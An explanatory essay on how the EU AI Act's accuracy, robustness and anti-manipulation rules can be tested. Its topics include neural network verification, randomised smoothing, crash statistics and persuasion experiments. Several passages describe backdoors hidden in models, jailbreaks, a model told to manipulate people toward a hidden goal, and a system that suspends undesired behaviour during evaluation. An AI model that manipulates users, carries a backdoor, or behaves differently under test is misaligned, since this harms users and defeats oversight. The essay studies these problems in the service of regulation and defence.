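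A high score may also mean that a language model has seen the questions before. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote over a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public test and compared each model's results on the two sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Testers can avoid this problem by using new questions, as long as the questions stay secret.

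General-purpose models do not even have a fixed task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The draft is not binding, but if authorities follow it, an all-purpose assistant would need an appropriate level of accuracy for every high-risk use its provider has not excluded, such as marking exams, sorting CVs and assessing credit. No single score could cover all of these uses. A provider that limits its product to marking exams at least knows what to test. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that, for free text, a narrow measure of factual accuracy can miss answers that oversimplify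 or flatter the user.

### What the provider declares

Since the Act sets no required level of accuracy, Article 15(3) requires the provider to state the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Annex IV requires more detail in the technical documentation: the metrics and why they suit the system, the overall expected accuracy, the accuracy for specific groups on whom the system is intended to be used, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

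Because of these duties, a hospital that reads "sensitivity 90%, precision 1.8%" can work out how many extra appointments it will need, and an inspector can ask why a provider reported an F-score with β = 1. To hide poor results for older patients, a provider would have to omit or falsify a required figure. But Annex IV does not explicitly require providers to report each metric separately, and the explanation can be thin, because neither the Act nor current standards prescribe its form.

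*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, sorts the evidence of compliance into yes-or-no items and items that need judgement. An assessor can answer yes or no to whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, but needs judgement to decide whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the system performs reliably in real conditions.

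Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for reliable measurement, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 mentions EU law on scales in this connection. An inspector can check a shop's scales with a known weight. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to that weight would be a benchmark, a common set of test cases with agreed answers.

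No benchmark of this kind seems to exist yet for high-risk systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* found it uncertain in 2026 whether anyone was developing one. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) has released six outside studies on assessing general-purpose models, but those relate to a different chapter of the Act. The Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) reviews the shortcomings of benchmarks, drawing on about 110 studies, and gives nine reasons for caution, according to a Commission summary.

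A shared benchmark for melanoma would still be useful, because companies could no longer choose their own photographs and buyers could compare products directly. It would not determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. The coming European standard on accuracy probably won't either. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that work on a separate accuracy part began only in August 2026, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part as not specific to any sector.

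After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. Monitoring can catch changes that no earlier test could have anticipated, but it detects some errors much more easily than others. A dermatologist soon discovers a false alarm from the mole program, but if the program wrongly clears somebody, the cancer may surface two years later at another hospital, and the provider may never hear of it. To measure sensitivity in use, hospitals would have to follow up a random sample of the people the program cleared. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the program would have missed about 20 melanomas among nearly 90,000 cleared people, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about one on average.

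### Driverless cars, where someone counts the crashes

Driving is a useful comparison because serious crashes are hard to overlook. Article 15 does not apply directly to driverless cars in most respects, because the EU will add corresponding requirements to its vehicle law separately. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

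This is as vague as "appropriate", but crash counts can do much of the work of applying it. The difficulty is that the worst crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

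without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. One fatal crash along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than people, say by 20%, takes billions of miles.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet's injury rate can be estimated much sooner. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. To see how much chance could matter, suppose that human drivers have four such crashes per million miles. They would have had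 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 194. A count of 194 could vary by chance by about 27 either way, so the reduction would lie between roughly 79% and 85%.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but an error in the comparison could be. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison is fair only if the human drivers drove in similar places and at similar times to its cars. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes a fair human rate difficult to establish. However, an error would have to be very large to explain the whole 82% difference. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than typical drivers do on the roads where the cars operate.

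The British standard requires more than that, because crash statistics for typical drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so only a rough comparison is possible. Waymo's cars would be less safe than these drivers only if careful people had less than 18% of the injury crashes that typical drivers have over the same distance. That seems unlikely, because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones.

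Even if no one had died, Waymo's 270 million miles would still be just short of the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. Results from American cities are also weak evidence of how well the cars would drive on the left in an English winter. Waymo keeps changing its software, so some of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

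## Resilience to faults and attacks (EU AI Act, Article 15)

A system that does well in tests can still fail when a part breaks or someone tries to deceive it. Article 15(4), in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a scratched lens that blurs the photographs a mole-checking program receives. Article 15(5) also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs, as when an applicant doctors a document so that a credit-scoring program misreads it.

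Providers can test a system's resilience to many faults by causing them on purpose. But nobody can currently confirm that a large neural network is resilient to attacks, because attackers look for weaknesses that the tests missed.

### What the two paragraphs require

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the legal terms with technical ones. Paragraph 4 corresponds to non-adversarial robustness, the ability to keep performing when data change or contain noise. Paragraph 5 corresponds mostly to adversarial robustness, the ability to resist deliberate manipulation. Paragraph 5 also covers model theft and "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a language model to ignore its safety rules.

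Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues take "appropriate" robustness to mean "as resilient as possible". Article 8(1) still takes the system's purpose and the state of the art into account, and Article 9(5) allows some remaining risk. Paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient", so its wording demands slightly less against attacks than paragraph 4 does against faults. Nolte and colleagues find this reasonable because a provider controls its own system better than it controls attackers. Testing also works better for faults, where the stricter duty applies.

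Several other terms are unclear. The list of weaknesses in paragraph 5 ends with "model flaws", which has no settled meaning in machine learning and could refer to programming mistakes or to anything an attacker can exploit. Systems must perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. A provider could measure how much accuracy varies from month to month but would not know how much variation the law allows. The Act also regulates whole systems, but most research tests only the models inside them. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results, for which no agreed method exists.

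A European standard could settle most of these questions by defining the terms. Providers would still need a way to show that a system meets the definitions.

### Testing for accidents

The maker of the mole program can blur its test photographs, dim them or cut off the network connection. Developers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on the original and altered data, but the size of the drop can be misleading. Suppose that blurring lowers program A's accuracy from 95% to 85% and program B's from 70% to 65%. B looks more robust because its accuracy falls less, but A still gets far more of the blurred photographs right. Nolte and colleagues add that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, so a provider can choose the metric that makes its model look best.

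If the blurred photographs are a random sample of those that clinics really produce, and the system makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its error rate. This limit covers only the faults that testers thought of. For other faults, Article 15(4) suggests backup or fail-safe plans. An inspector can check these plans directly, for instance by unplugging a camera to see whether the machine stops.

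Feedback loops are harder to test for. A credit-scoring system that keeps learning after release gets repayment data only from people it approved. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one district, it never receives the data that would correct the error. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible". A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, but would have to accept some bad loans. Nolte and colleagues point out that the provision mentions only systems that continue to learn. A fixed model can have a similar problem if its decisions change the population it will later assess.

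### Proving that no attack exists

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker can raise or lower each number by one, a change nobody would notice, there are up to 3^3072 versions of the image, or about 10^1466. That is too many to test, but a mathematical proof can cover them all at once.

Such a proof has to account for the network's internal units. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Once the case is fixed for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

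*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given input violates a property, but no known method can quickly find a violating input, or rule one out, for every network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

This concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are easier to verify. The tool that Katz and colleagues built avoids splitting most units into two cases. They used it on 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-warning system for drones. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

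*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification tools have improved a great deal since then. The winner among thirteen tools, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The tests included the drone networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although some of these problems had originally taken days. Second place went to a tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

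The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (the numbers set during training), and the largest had 138 million. The transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were much smaller than the largest. Those in the image-recognition test had two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, because contributors had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

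Even for small image classifiers, the guarantees are expensive. These are results for three networks whose developers trained them specifically to make proofs easier:

| Image set | Largest change to each colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct under every such change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
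| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The network protected against the larger changes classifies only 57% of ordinary images correctly. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee against changes that may never occur.

Verification tools also make mistakes. One unfinished entrant gave 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such result. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running it through the network, but when a tool reports that none exists, others usually have to trust it. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

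### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee and works for larger networks. It adds random noise to each of many copies of a photograph, has the classifier label them all, and takes the most frequent label as the answer. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, a small change to the original photograph cannot change enough labels to alter the answer.

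*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves how large the change may be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. The answer stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

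The proof uses the worst-case classifier consistent with the two probabilities. At worst, a change of length d lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two are equal when d reaches R, so the leading label remains the most probable under any shorter change.

Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −2.326, so

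R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each. That change has a length of √3, or about 1.73, which is more than the guarantee covers. If an attacker spread a change of length R evenly over a photograph with 150,528 colour values, each would change by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. More noise would increase R but would also make the mole harder to see.

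Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the computer estimates them from a sample. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), the 2019 work used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying an image falsely. With a stated confidence level, this counts as verification, but of a narrow property. Each photograph needs its own certificate, which does not cover a tilted camera or a different crop if these change the pixels by more than R. The certificate also does not show that the answer is right. If the program calls a melanoma harmless, smoothing can certify that it will keep doing so under every small change.

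### Backdoors that testing cannot find

An attacker may also interfere before the system is finished, by manipulating its training data or pre-trained components. Article 15(5) requires, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" both kinds of attack. In some cases, no realistic tester could detect the attack.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for loan decisions. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant details. The bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because almost no ordinary application contains the details that trigger it.

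The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions. One applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input for which the backdoored program and the original give different outputs. A tester who can read the program's code might still notice the backdoor.

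The other result holds even if the tester has the complete model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, assuming that certain mathematical problems, some related to modern encryption, are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. They left open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, so the result does not establish that a company could hide such a backdoor in one of today's large language models from someone who inspects its weights.

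Where the result applies, no efficient inspection can certify robustness by passing every robust classifier and failing every backdoored one. If a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, but someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them, the backdoored versions look the same as the robust ones to every efficient test, even though a small change to any input can fool them. An efficient inspection that separated the two groups would detect the backdoor, contradicting the assumption that it is undetectable.

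Later research has found some ways around the problem. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for 85% of inputs and makes errors on the rest, which are scattered at random. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then have it add the results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Most of the time, all three calculations avoid the faulty inputs, so the most common answer is correct, and the user never has to find out which inputs are faulty.

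This works because addition has a known structure. The paper extends the idea to planted backdoors, but only for tasks whose true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, and nobody has shown that recognising melanoma is such a task. Randomised smoothing does not solve the problem either, because it works only if the classifier is right about most inputs near the photograph, and a malicious developer can make the classifier wrong about all of them.

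Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a result more favourable to defenders when attackers can act only through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn the backdoor's secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. But the result concerns reconstructing the rule, and a defender who does not suspect a backdoor has no examples of what triggers it.

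A customer could also demand proof that the supplier trained the model correctly and generated the random numbers honestly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues find this option best suited to customers who buy only computing power. If the supplier also designs the training, proof that it followed its own design is of little help.

### Language models

Language models are harder to verify than image classifiers, partly because of their size. Adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Text therefore lacks the convenient neighbourhoods of similar inputs that proofs about images depend on, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains. Errors from the approximations that make verification faster also accumulate from layer to layer, until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

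One benchmark in the 2026 competition offers a partial solution. Its designers used a language model to convert each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and treated each list as a point. They drew the smallest box around those points, and the tools had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But a rewording that the designers did not include may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

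*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that existing guarantees for full-size language models cover a filter around the model, its average behaviour on a given mix of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces during use, but not the model's worst-case behaviour. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops guaranteed limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, which earlier methods could only estimate. These limits are valuable for ordinary use but less reassuring against an attacker who can choose the prompts and try as often as they like.

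Attackers seem to have the advantage for now. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks on language models from 2023 to 2025 and more than 200 on defences. It finds that new attacks appear more often than updates to defences, and that most defences have no provable guarantees. Paper counts are a crude measure, since one good defence could stop many attacks. The same work predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible even for models with billions of parameters.

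### Why ordinary software is easier

Proofs about ordinary software are beginning to take much less work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, a post from October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs. Such proofs used to take experts years, and those for the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

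Claude can write proofs without anyone having to trust it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the language model can try again. The same model could help write proofs about neural networks, but somebody would first have to state exactly what to prove.

Such a statement is often available for ordinary software. In one of Anthropic's examples, test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error has an exact definition that does not depend on what the program is for, but "this photograph shows a melanoma" has no exact definition in terms of pixels. Developers train a network on examples because they cannot write down the rule, so they have no rule to check the network against.

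The drone networks are an exception because their five inputs are quantities such as speed and direction, which engineers can use to define a safe answer. For photographs, researchers usually prove stability instead, because this only requires comparing the network's answers for two similar inputs, and they don't need to know which answer is correct.

Proofs can also cover the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a language model controls a hospital's medicine cart. Proving that the control software never lets the cart exceed walking speed, whatever the model outputs, does not require knowing how the model works. The proof would hold even if an attacker took over the model completely, as long as the attacker could not also replace the control software.

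### What providers can show instead

The simplest evidence of resistance to attack is the success rate of known attacks on a fixed test set. In Paul and Nandy's automatic checks, the developer declares a maximum rate based on the AI system's earlier results and a minimum standard taken from the state of the art. The checks also report each class of attack separately, so good results against one class cannot hide poor results against another. These checks are useful for noticing when an update makes the AI system worse.

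But a fixed test set contains yesterday's attacks, and a developer can train the system to resist exactly those. The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A report of "2% attack success" may therefore describe a system that most persistent attackers will defeat.

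Red teaming by experts can find attacks that are not in any test set. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to do it and document the results. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the value of finding none depends on the experts' skill, time and access. Finding none also puts no upper limit on the failure rate, because experts do not pick attacks at random. A report should at least state how many people tried, for how long and with what information about the system.

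International standards offer methods for more formal evidence. The JRC noted in 2024 that ISO/IEC standards had begun to cover robustness techniques for some kinds of AI. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A provider that follows it has a sound procedure for selecting and applying these methods, but must still choose which property to prove and how large an input change to allow. It could set a limit so small that the proof succeeds but any attacker could exceed it.

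Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate or statement of conformity under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers them. An assessor can examine password rules, encryption and software updates with established methods. If the certificate covers only these, the presumption does not extend to manipulated inputs or poisoned data. If it also covers those attacks, the assessor is no better able than anyone else to verify that the system resists them. Nolte and colleagues also note a mismatch between the two laws, since the Cybersecurity Act includes accidental threats in cybersecurity, while the AI Act treats them as a matter of robustness.

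Under the state-of-the-art qualifier, a provider that fails to stop an attack nobody knows how to stop may still comply. This is fair to the provider, and a law that demanded the impossible would in effect ban the product. But, as with accuracy, a weak product can pass if its competitors are equally weak. A state-of-the-art defence may also become useless within months, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reassess the required level.

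Limiting the damage a successful attack can do is probably the most dependable option. The JRC expects standards to set security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially where protection for the model itself "cannot be expected to be perfectly effective". An assistant that reads a company's e-mail cannot transfer money if its account has no permission to make payments, and an inspector can verify those permissions. Such limits help less with a program that ranks job applications, because an attacker would want to change the ranking itself.

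## Absence of manipulation (EU AI Act, Article 5)

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and thereby distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. A breach can bring the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

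No existing test can establish that an AI system doesn't manipulate people. Providers don't have to prove this before a sale, but a provider that wants to be sure it obeys the ban has to find out whether its system does.

### What an authority would have to show

Suppose a retired teacher moves her savings into a risky fund after chatting for a month with an investment app's chatbot. To establish a breach, an authority would have to show that the chatbot used a forbidden technique whose objective or effect was to materially distort her behaviour. It would also have to show that the technique appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, leading her to take one she would not otherwise have taken. Finally, it would have to show that this decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

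*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (European Commission, February 2025) explains how to read these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Subliminal techniques are the easiest to check for. The guidelines' examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and spoken messages hidden under other sounds. An inspector can find such images by going through a video frame by frame. Manipulative techniques are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to influence it, in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, such as messages tailored to someone's psychological weak points. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information,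 as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. A chatbot that produces false information by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

To assess whether an AI system distorts behaviour, the European Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law. An authority has to show only that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, not that anyone's behaviour changed. Under the Commission's guidelines, this average consumer test "is not a statistical test", so no particular percentage of people has to be affected. If the manipulation is tailored to individuals, authorities may consider a particular person instead. This makes the ban workable, but authorities have to rely on their own judgement of how a typical person would react, without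 measuring the effect on behaviour.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Injuries and deaths count, but bruises are too minor. For harm between those extremes, authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines set no minimum for the teacher's financial loss.

### Where persuasion ends

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as being open about the system's objectives, providing relevant and accurate information, and leaving people free to weigh it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense.

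A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to support them better, is persuading them, while one that does so secretly and charges more when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. Many ordinary conversations are harder to classify. If the chatbot warns the teacher that inflation will reduce the value of her savings, it is appealing to fear, but the warning may also be true. If it tells her that an offer ends tonight, whether the urgency is false depends on when the offer actually ends. An inspector therefore cannot always identify manipulation from a transcript.

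Whether a system is banned can also depend on how it later affects its users. Under the guidelines, a companion app whose humanlike features make it more engaging is unlikely to cause significant harm, provided that it does not foster unhealthy attachment. An app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour could fall under the ban, even though both apps could run the same software.

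### Whose purpose counts

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but a chatbot's maker may have had none, and it is unclear what it would mean for the chatbot itself to have intent. Li and colleagues take the word to mean that "absolute proof of manipulative purpose" is expected, which would make the ban nearly impossible to apply.

The European Commission reads the ban much more broadly, so a system can breach it even if nobody intended the system to manipulate anyone. The system may have learned to manipulate from training data that contain a lot of manipulation, or because human raters scored manipulative answers higher during training. Without this reading, a company could avoid liability by not checking what its system had learned.

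But the guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. An authority must distinguish a system that objectively aims to manipulate from one that manipulates incidentally, although both may produce the same sentences. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that an AI agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the inner state it would indicate in a human.

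An inspector could still look for an aim in a practical sense. Suppose the investment chatbot invents deadlines when a customer hesitates over a fund that earns the company a commission, but never when the customer hesitates over other funds. This pattern would be good evidence that the invented deadlines serve a goal, whatever is happening inside the model. To find the pattern, the inspector would need to know which goal to suspect.

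### Why testing cannot show that manipulation is absent

Manipulation is a causal effect on a person's reasoning. Knowing whether the chatbot changed the teacher's decision would require knowing what she would have done without it, which nobody can observe. An experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning people to two groups, letting only one group talk to the chatbot, and comparing how many in each group choose the risky fund.

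Small effects require large groups. Say that 50% of people choose the risky fund without the chatbot and 52% with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that an experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

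The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The experiment needs about 19,600 people in total, and its result holds for one message, one topic and one population. Testing three topics in three countries would take about 176,000 people. Detecting a shift of one percentage point instead of two would take four times as many.

If equal shares of both groups of 9,800 chose the risky fund, that would not show that the effect is zero. The 95% confidence interval would still include a shift of about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, which is about 14,000 people among a million customers.

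An average can also hide effects on individuals. If the chatbot talked 3% of customers into the fund and another 3% out of it, the average effect would be zero. The chatbot might also have no effect on most people but a strong one on those who are lonely or recently bereaved. Researchers can study such people separately, but only if they know whom to look for and can recruit enough of them.

Manipulation may also build up over months. According to the guidelines, psychological harms can accumulate and may not be apparent at first, while a typical online experiment lasts one sitting. Researchers could follow people for half a year, but many would drop out, and those who stayed might be the ones most attached to the chatbot.

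Researchers also cannot test directly whether a chatbot meets the condition of significant harm, because it would be unethical to set out to ruin someone's finances or health. They have to measure milder outcomes and estimate from those how likely serious harm is.

### What experiments have found

Language models can persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research, including experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. Other large experiments found that the amount of factual content in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how much the replies were tailored to the individual. In some studies, models persuaded people more effectively than humans who had a financial incentive to succeed.

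These results do not establish whether the models manipulated anyone. Persuading people with facts is mostly lawful, but a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead. The guidelines cite a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information may be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation itself, testing their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a question, such as which of two food supplements they preferred, from 0 to 100. A third of them then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these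 conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other half they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

Participants then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the finance studies, for example, they could stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. At the end, the researchers revealed that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

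The model was most effective on finance, where both versions changed people's minds more often than the cards did and led more people to stake money. On public policy, both versions also changed more beliefs than the cards, with no significant difference between the version told to manipulate and the version given only a hidden goal. The results on health were weaker. The version with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards, perhaps partly because those cards, which imitated focus group reviews, were unusually convincing.

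The researchers also used a language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only the hidden goal and no such instructions. Although the tested model used these techniques more than three times as often when instructed to, it was not significantly more persuasive on policy.

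People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where it spoke ill of other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

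This test is unusually thorough, but it has two limitations that matter for the ban. First, its outcome measures count every change of belief or behaviour, whether it came from sound arguments, manipulation or people's general tendency to defer to machines. Second, each topic had only about 370 people per group in each country. By the formula above, groups of that size can reliably detect a shift from 50% to about 60%, but not to 52%. Combining the three countries lowers the detectable shift to about 6 percentage points, so there could be a moderate difference between the two versions even though the test found no significant one.

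Combining results from different countries also hides differences between them. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tested its chatbot only on Americans would know little about its effect on Indians, and effects may also differ among the EU's 27 member states.

### What companies and regulators check instead

Forbidden design features are the easiest substitute to inspect. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead or pressure users, on online platforms. The European Commission counts them as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5 when they are likely to cause significant harm. An inspector can see that a countdown clock restarts each time the page loads, or that the button for cancelling a subscription is hard to find. A chatbot's replies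 are harder to cover with a list, because it writes new ones for every user. The DeepMind results also suggest that a list may include techniques that have little effect and omit some that are effective.

Tests with simulated users are much cheaper than experiments on people. One language model plays the customer, another plays the adviser, and a third counts manipulative replies. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight after every update. But a simulated customer cannot lose money, and a change in its stated opinion is not evidence that a person would change theirs. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative techniques more often in artificially generated dialogues than with real participants. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the guidelines' examples of deception include a system that suspends undesired behaviour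 during an evaluation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document from 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This part of the code concerns providers of the most advanced models, whose extra duties cover "risks of large-scale harm", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A provider that signs the code commits to assessing the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. The European Parliament's research service notes that following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. Nor does it settle whether a product obeys Article 5, because a model that poses little danger to society at large could still manipulate an individual customer into serious harm.

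Usage policies are another substitute. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts with the companies that deploy their systems. This makes it harder for a deployer to claim ignorance, and an inspector can check the contract in minutes. But a contract does not affect manipulation that the model learned in training. The guidelines therefore also call for "effective and verifiable measures", such as technical safeguards and user controls, as far as these are feasible and proportionate.

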